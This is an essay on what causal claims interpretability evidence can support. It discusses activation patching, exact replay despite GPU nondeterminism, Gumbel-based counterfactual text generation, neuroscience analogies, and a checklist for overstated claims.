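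*Causal inference*, a student thesis by van der Ster, divides the ways around this problem into scientific and statistical ones and notes that none of them is provable. One scientific solution is to test the same case twice, assuming that the time of the test makes no difference (temporal stability) and that the first test leaves no lasting effect (causal transience). A brain may violate both assumptions. In an artificial network, the weights stay fixed and a new run can start without any activations from the last one. Researchers can also check the assumptions by running an unchanged input twice and comparing all the activations.

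Researchers can calculate how changing an activation affects a neural network's output on an individual prompt, because they can run the prompt both with and without the change. In a brain experiment, they cannot observe the same trial both ways, but they can estimate the average effect by stimulating on randomly chosen trials. If the animal turns left on half the trials with stimulation and half the trials without it, the stimulation may have done nothing, or it may have reversed the animal's choice every time. In a neural network, running each prompt with and without the change would distinguish these cases.

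Pairing also greatly reduces the number of prompts an experiment needs. Suppose the logit difference varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3, and an ablation lowers it by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A researcher who could run each prompt only once, either with or without the ablation, would need about 1,800 prompts in each group to estimate the average effect with a standard error of 0.1. Running each prompt both ways gives the same standard error with only 25 prompts.

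Those 25 prompts are still a sample. The effect on each is exact, but researchers usually want to know about prompts in general, which requires error bars and a sensible choice of prompts. If the effect depends mainly on the template, a thousand prompts built from five templates may provide little more evidence than five prompts. Selection can also bias the estimate, as it does when researchers choose the best layer for a probe. The largest average effect among 10,000 ablated units tends to be an overestimate, and measuring that unit's effect again on new prompts removes the bias.

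### Correlation as a way to choose what to test

Testing everything can be impractical even when any unit can be tested. One ablation measures a unit's effect on everything downstream, so testing each of the 16,384 autoencoder features in the truth study takes 16,384 extra runs per prompt. Testing every pair would take about 134 million runs. By contrast, one set of recordings is enough to calculate how strongly every feature correlates with the output.

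Correlation is useful here for choosing which features to test. If a test shows that one of them has no influence, only a few runs have been wasted. In a brain study without stimulation, the same mistake could go undetected and be published as the finding.

Influential units that never reach the list, such as u₁ in the product network, are harder to deal with. Adding units with large average squared gradients to the list would catch u₁. Another safeguard is to ablate a random sample of the rejected units. If none of 200 sampled units has an effect, probably fewer than 1.5 per cent of all the rejected units are influential.

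### How exact a replay is

Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The same request can get a slightly different result when a server is busier. The server processes several users' requests together, in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics processor (GPU) splits up its sums. Thinking Machines found that the unpredictable order in which the GPU's parallel parts finish, a common explanation for varying outputs, is not the main cause. The same matrix multiplication on the same data gave identical bits a thousand times in a row.

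The order of addition usually doesn't affect which token is chosen, but it can when two tokens are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". With software that adds in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. That software is slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, even an improved version took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software.

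Small numerical differences are more likely to change longer outputs. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a reasoning model on mathematics problems with 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The outputs diverged on over 90 per cent of the problems in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, and on 2.2 per cent with 32-bit numbers.

Higher precision makes the differences smaller but doesn't remove their cause. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) instead fixed the order of every addition in a model's linear layers, which do most of the computation. In all seven test cases, the results were identical to the last bit on three generations of GPU. Attention and some other steps still use ordinary software, so this does not guarantee identical results for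 the whole model.

Cooper and colleagues also traced some variation to the prompts rather than to arithmetic. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so experiments that ran past midnight used different inputs. In one comparison, this made up to 37.6 per cent of prompts appear to diverge between GPUs. A replay is exact only if the researcher saves the tokens that the model received, not just the question.

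For an intervention on one forward pass, on one machine, these problems are easy to control. The researcher can use the same batch size for the patched and unpatched runs, and can check the set-up by copying an activation into the run it came from, which should leave the output unchanged. If the output does change, an effect must be larger than that change to be meaningful.

Rounding can also hide or exaggerate small effects. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. The largest change that Xun measured in the Pythia models was 0.016. If a token's score is about 20, rounding would turn a change that small into either 0 or 0.125. Experiments on small effects therefore need 32-bit scores.

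### Replaying text that a model sampled

Chat models usually choose tokens at random, according to their probabilities. If a researcher repeats a run with new random draws, the text will change even without an intervention. The Gumbel-max trick separates the draws from the rest of the computation. For each token i in the vocabulary, the computer draws a number gᵢ from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and selects the token with the largest value of

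ℓᵢ + gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for that token. This selects every token with exactly the right probability. A researcher who has saved the draws can intervene on an activation, let the model compute new scores, and add the same draws again.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with two tokens. A has probability 0.6, B has 0.4, and the model selects A. If a change raises A's probability to 0.7, a replay with the same random draws is certain to select A again. Because A won the first time, B's draw cannot have exceeded A's by more than ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. To win the replay, it would have to exceed A's by more than ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.

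The random draws used to generate a text are often not saved. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) work backwards from the text, sampling draws that would have produced each observed token, and then reuse those draws in an altered model. Because many sets of draws fit the same text, this gives a range of possible counterfactuals, whereas a saved set would give only one.

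Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects. In one test, they edited the weights of GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They had the original model continue 500 openings from Wikipedia sentences, most of which had nothing to do with the Louvre, and then generated the counterfactual continuations. A perfectly targeted edit would have changed almost none of them, but the typical difference, measured by how many changes turn one text into the other, was 10 to 15 per cent. The other kinds of alteration were less precise. When Llama 3 was given its instruction-tuned weights, the person described in one text changed from an Egyptian weightlifter to a squash player.

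Differences between the text generated by the original and altered models overstate the direct effect of an alteration, because each changed token becomes part of the input for every later one. To isolate the direct effect, a researcher can stop at the first changed token, or feed both models the same text and compare their probabilities at each position. The second method may test the altered model on text that it would rarely generate.

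Replaying saved draws can also preserve too much of the original output. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that it always raises the probability of the token first observed. If "blue" was the fifth word of an answer about colours, its draw at that position was probably high, so a replay with a question about food would still favour "blue" as the fifth word, even though that position now has a different role in the sentence.

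Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects to the whole approach. Many sampling procedures produce the same probabilities but different counterfactuals, so the answer depends on a choice that has nothing to do with the model. In one of Beckers's examples, the middle of three outcomes occurs, and the researcher asks what would have happened in a situation where the three have probabilities 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The Gumbel method gives 0.35, 0 and 0.65, but nothing in the observation justifies this shift. Using the computer's actual random numbers would be no better. If they depended on the clock, the answer to "what if the prompt had been different?" would depend on when the model was run.

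Beckers treats the choice of token as truly random. To find out what a model might have said to another prompt, one simply runs it on that prompt, as often as necessary:

P(counterfactual output y* | observed x and y, new prompt x*) = P(y* | x*)

The proof relies on every output token depending on the entire prompt. Once the prompt changes, every later token is chosen under different conditions, so the observed choices carry no information about the new ones. Beckers leaves changes to the model's parameters for future work and does not consider changes to its activations.

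The disagreement matters less for research on influence than it seems, because it concerns which word the model would have selected. The probabilities are not random once the text and the intervention are fixed, so a logit difference is an individual counterfactual on either view. Saved draws are still useful for reducing noise when two models have to generate text freely. Beckers accepts such uses, but warns that favouring the original output makes it harder to find a small change in the prompt that would have led to a very different answer.

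### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much the standard methods of neuroscience could reveal about a system to which they had complete access. They studied the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. A simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors and every wire. The chip is deterministic, its wiring is completely known, and textbooks explain how it works, so they could check their findings against the known answer.

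"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" removed each transistor in a simulated chip in turn and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors were necessary for only one game. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needed performs some simple operation, such as part of an addition, that the other games did not happen to need, so it would be misleading to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor".

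The passive methods also produced plausible results. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although the five examples Jonas and Kording show had no direct role in setting it. Granger causality correctly showed that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but it missed an obvious influence in the opposite direction.

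Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns and compared these with 25 known signals. Two patterns matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. The researchers could recognise these signals only because engineers had already named them, and nobody has such a list for a trained language model.

None of this came close to an engineering student's explanation, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers from the registers through an adder. The failure was partly due to the experiment. Starting a game involves many operations at once, and whether the game starts is a crude measure of a lesion's effect. Jonas and Kording say the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Interpretability researchers can easily set up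 such a task, for instance by giving a model only addition problems.

Even when units can be set directly and runs replayed exactly, someone still has to think of the right variable to test. An engineer who suspects that a wire holds the carry in an addition can switch it from 0 to 1 and check that the sum rises by exactly the value of the next binary place. This is a much stronger test than removing a transistor, but the engineer would not get the idea for it from a list of 1,560 essential transistors. Similarly, Jonas and Kording expect that the right account of the brain's structure will be fairly easy to test once someone has proposed it.

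In a trained network, the researcher also has to decide what counts as a part, since the same activations can be divided into units, directions or autoencoder features. With direct access, the researcher can determine whether a chosen part affects a chosen output on a given prompt, provided that the inserted value is realistic and later layers do not compensate. This does not show what the part represents. Replaying Tiwari and colleagues' ablation exactly would change the same answers every time, but it would not show whether the features represent truth or a general tendency to say "True". A researcher would have to think of both explanations before designing a test to distinguish them.

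## Which claim each kind of evidence supports

Readers can look for such rival explanations only if researchers report clearly what they measured. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that interpretability researchers specify, for every claim, the quantity their method estimates, the class of interventions involved, and the explanations their evidence cannot tell apart.

An estimand is the quantity a study aims to estimate. For a probe, it is how well a chosen class of probe can predict a label from the activations. For an ablation, it is the average change in a chosen output over a set of prompts. The intervention class defines which activations the researcher may change and how. Explanations that would produce the same evidence form an equivalence class. For example, if an activation correlates with the output, the class includes both the activation influencing the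 output and a common cause influencing both.

More data of the same kind may not narrow the set of explanations that fit it. A plain autoencoder compresses an activation into a short list of coefficients and then reconstructs it. If someone mixes the coefficients and reverses the mixing during reconstruction, the output is exactly the same, so a good reconstruction cannot show whether one coefficient stands for food and another for service, or whether each is a blend of the two. Requiring sparse coefficients rules out many of the blends, though not necessarily all.

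How much of this ambiguity matters depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a linear classifier works equally well with any invertible linear mixture of the coefficients. Steering may need only the right group of directions, while editing a single fact requires the individual directions.

### Three results about sentiment

Joshi and colleagues use the example of a linear probe that predicts sentiment from layer 12 with 92 per cent accuracy. Suppose the researcher also asks the model whether it would recommend each restaurant, and reverses the activation's component along the probe's direction.

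| Evidence | Result | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 92 per cent accuracy on new reviews | A linear probe can decode sentiment from layer 12 | The model computes sentiment in layer 12 |
| Average intervention effect | "Yes" answers fall from 70 to 45 per cent over 500 reviews | This change lowers the share of "yes" answers on reviews like these | This direction is the model's only route for sentiment, or works the same way on film reviews |
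| Single-run counterfactual | On one review, "yes" becomes "no" | The model would have answered "no" to this prompt if the activation had had this value | The model would have answered "no" if it had judged the review unfavourable |

The unsupported claims may still be true, but they need other evidence. A researcher can test whether the direction works on film reviews by repeating the experiment on them. Showing that no other route exists is much harder, because the researcher has to search for alternatives.

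### Counterfactuals about activations and about concepts

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. In the standard method they describe for answering a counterfactual question, one infers the unrecorded factors that explain what happened, changes the variable of interest, and then works out what follows with those factors held fixed. In their view, activation patching carries out only the second step, because it lacks the structural model (the equations linking the variables) that the other two need.

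This seems too pessimistic for claims about activations. The network's equations are a structural model, and a forward pass has no unrecorded factors to infer, so rerunning the pass with the patched activation gives the counterfactual scores.

Joshi and colleagues also classify necessity (whether this output would have changed if the component had been ablated) as a counterfactual question. One extra run is enough to answer it for a single prompt and a stated replacement value.

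Their doubt is well founded when the claim is about a concept. Suppose that in a set of reviews, every favourable one is polite and every unfavourable one is rude. Two units respond as follows, and the model recommends the restaurant when y is positive:

favourable and polite: h₁ = 1, h₂ = 1
unfavourable and rude: h₁ = −1, h₂ = −1
y = h₂

A researcher wants to know whether the model would still have recommended a restaurant if it had represented a favourable review as unfavourable. Setting h₁ to −1 leaves y at 1, which suggests that it would, but setting h₂ to −1 makes y equal to −1, which suggests that it would not. Both calculations are exact, and sentiment can be decoded perfectly from either unit on these reviews. The researcher still doesn't know which change corresponds to a change in sentiment.

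Rude but favourable reviews would help separate sentiment from politeness. If they produce h₁ = 1 and h₂ = −1, then h₁ follows sentiment and h₂ follows politeness. The model would still have recommended the restaurant, because its answer depends on politeness. Joshi and colleagues have this kind of supervision in mind, with data in which one concept changes while the other stays the same.

Pearl's hierarchy is an awkward measure of how ambitious an interpretability claim is. It puts counterfactuals at the top, but in a forward pass they are the easiest causal results to obtain, and an average intervention effect is the mean of many of them. It is harder to generalise from the tested prompts to others, or to infer what an activation represents.

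### How often the wording goes beyond the evidence

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues assigned one of Pearl's causal levels to the method behind each claim and one to the claim's wording. The wording was at a higher level than the method in 53.5 per cent of the claims they could score. Typically, a paper described a patching result with words such as "encodes" or "the circuit". This mismatch was about as common in the body of the papers as in the abstracts, so the limited space in abstracts does not explain it.

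The percentage is uncertain because language models did most of the annotation. When seven models classified the same claims with the same instructions, the share of claims whose language was stronger than their evidence ranged from 34 to 66 per cent. The models' agreement on the level of the language was also below the threshold that Joshi and colleagues set in advance. The study measures how readers could interpret the wording, and Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

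The scheme is also inconsistent about what the words mean. Its instructions for annotators put "encodes" at the counterfactual level, while its checklist for researchers puts "X encodes Y" at the level of association. A probing paper that uses the word would therefore overstate its evidence by two levels according to the instructions and not at all according to the checklist. Interchange interventions, the swaps used in DAS, are classed as intervention in the instructions and as counterfactual in the checklist. Because the scheme's terms are inconsistent, researchers would do better to describe the operation they performed.

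Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, focus on assumptions instead of verbs. They want papers that make causal claims to list the assumptions behind those claims, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. They take this practice from econometrics and do not require Pearl's framework. For patching, one assumption they list is that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. A high recovery score cannot confirm that assumption, as the earlier example of such a circuit showed.

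Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on such assumptions in any of ten papers, although six discussed them in part. They also report none in a larger set of 30, but the coders for that set saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have found a section in the body of a paper.

### What a connectivity graph has to specify

Neuroscience is more useful for claims about the pattern of connections among many components. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), a paper for a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, proposes a careful transfer of methods from network neuroscience, the study of brains as graphs. It matches the three kinds of connectivity to weights, activation correlations and patching effects, much as the table near the start does, but it also allows effective connectivity to be estimated from gradients.

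A transformer can be represented by many different graphs, since the nodes could be neurons, attention heads or autoencoder features, and the edges could be correlations or patching effects. *A Path Already Walked* therefore proposes a "graph contract", in which researchers declare the nodes, the rule that turns measurements into edges, the distribution of prompts, the null model, and the behaviour that the graph should predict. A null model is a set of comparison graphs that share some basic properties with the real one but are otherwise random.

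Small-worldness, a common measure in brain research, shows why the null model matters. Let C be the clustering of a graph, meaning how often two neighbours of a node are also connected to each other, and let L be the average number of steps between nodes. Then

σ = (C / C_random) / (L / L_random)

and a value well above 1 indicates unusually high clustering combined with short paths. Suppose a graph of attention heads has C = 0.30 and L = 2.2. Fully random graphs with the same number of edges have C = 0.10 and L = 2.0, which gives σ = 2.7. Random graphs that also keep the number of edges between each pair of layers have C = 0.28 and L = 2.2, which gives σ = 1.07. In this case, nearly all the apparent structure comes from the arrangement of the layers.

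*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) describes artificial networks wired like a fly's motion-vision circuit that seemed to have an advantage over randomly wired ones. This advantage changed substantially after the researchers corrected a difference in how the networks were initialised and used a stricter comparison, in which the random graphs kept each node's number of connections.

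For the edges, *A Path Already Walked* offers an estimate of effective connectivity from component a to component b:

EC(a→b) = average over prompts of the sum of squared slopes of b with respect to a

These slopes form a block of the Jacobian. The paper describes the estimate as a local proxy, not an intervention. Like the gradients in attribution patching, the proxy measures only local sensitivity, so it can be zero for a connection where a patch has a large effect. Squaring also removes the sign, so a connection that raises the output looks the same as one that lowers it.

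The proxy is still closer to influence than a correlation is, because it comes from the network's equations. If Zheng and colleagues had used it instead of correlations, their single-layer graphs would have no edges.

*A Path Already Walked* reports no experiments on transformers. It lists eight hypotheses, each with a result that would count against it. One is that the most highly connected heads or features are also unusually well connected to one another and overlap with those that matter most for behaviour. As a first test, the paper suggests building a graph with attention heads as nodes and patching effects as edges, then checking whether the graph's shape predicts the results of new patches better than counting components does. Until someone runs such tests, the value of these graph measures for language models is a conjecture. The paper also acknowledges that researchers can change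 the result by adjusting thresholds, prompts or the null model, so it is important to separate discovery from validation, as it suggests.

### Whether to keep the neuroscience terms

The best argument for the borrowed vocabulary is that a researcher who calls a set of correlations "functional connectivity" can find decades of work on null models and on false links due to common causes. The term is also narrower than Pearl's "association", which covers both a correlation between two units and a probe's ability to predict a label.

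*A Path Already Walked* also considers a model whose behaviour changes after further training although its weights barely change. Comparing the weights could miss differences that comparing patching effects would reveal. The new behaviour still comes entirely from the changed weights, but the patching effects may show more clearly which weight changes matter.

However, "effective connectivity" could refer to a patch, a gradient or a model fitted to recordings, so it is unclear from the term what was changed. The expression do(h := v) specifies the activation and its new value, and a reader who also has the prompts and the output measure can repeat the experiment.

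The terms have also caused confusion in neuroscience. Mehler and Kording object that "connectivity", "flow" and "effective" all suggest causes in ordinary English, while the methods behind them compute forms of correlation. Some researchers, for instance, link these networks to the idea that the brain saves on wiring, although two regions can be correlated without a direct connection between them. Mehler and Kording's examples of misleading language include a 2008 paper that Kording co-wrote, which credited such methods with revealing a great deal about interactions between brain structures. The paper could have said instead that the activity of some neurons helps to predict that of others. Mehler and Kording recommend "interregional signal correlations" as a more accurate name for most of these results.

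Some critics object to the term "effective connectivity" in particular because the connectivity is causal only within the fitted model, yet researchers describe the coefficients of dynamic causal models as the strengths of real synaptic connections.

Ravfogel and colleagues find that papers on language models often use Pearl's more exact terms loosely too, especially "counterfactual". Still, notation like do(h := v) makes it easier to notice when a paper leaves out v. Pearl's terms are better for claims about particular units or directions. "Functional connectivity" is useful for graphs of correlations, provided the report makes clear that they are correlations. "Effective connectivity" is best left to neuroscience, since interpretability researchers can write "patching effect" or "gradient" without losing any meaning. They can still use the null models without adopting the term.

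### A checklist applied to an invented report

A hypothetical report is titled "The model's sentiment network". A linear probe decodes sentiment from layer 12 with 94 per cent accuracy. Ablating the probe's direction lowers the model's accuracy on the question "Is this review favourable?" from 88 to 71 per cent. Eight attention heads correlate strongly with one another, and the report calls them an effective sentiment network. On one sarcastic review, ablation changes the answer from "no" to "yes". The report concludes that the model would have missed the sarcasm if it had not represented sentiment.

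| Question for the reader | Problem in the report | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| What did the probe have to beat? | No baseline | Give the share of the more common label and the score on an untrained network |
| What value did the researcher insert, and where? | "Ablated" could mean several things | State the replacement value, the tokens and the prompts |
| Would a different change of similar size do the same? | No control directions | Ablate random directions and one for politeness, matched for how much of the activation they remove |
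| Is the claim about an activation or a concept? | The sarcasm claim is about a concept | Report only that this ablation changed this answer |
| What are the graph's nodes, edges, prompts and null model? | The edges are correlations, and there is no null model | Drop "effective", compare with similar heads from the same layers, and patch the heads to test for influence |
| Which inputs does the claim cover? | All the data are English restaurant reviews | Limit the claim to those, or test other kinds of text |

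Suppose the researchers then run the missing controls. Half the reviews are favourable, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, and a probe on an untrained network reaches 81 per cent. Ablating matched random directions lowers the model's accuracy by 3 points on average, but ablating the politeness direction lowers it by 15, almost as much as the 17 points for the sentiment direction. The eight heads correlate no more strongly than similar heads in the same layers.

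The researchers can now say that training made sentiment easier to decode from layer 12 and that the probe's direction influences the model's answers about English restaurant reviews. They have little evidence that this influence is specific to sentiment and none that the eight heads form a network, so the report needs a new title.
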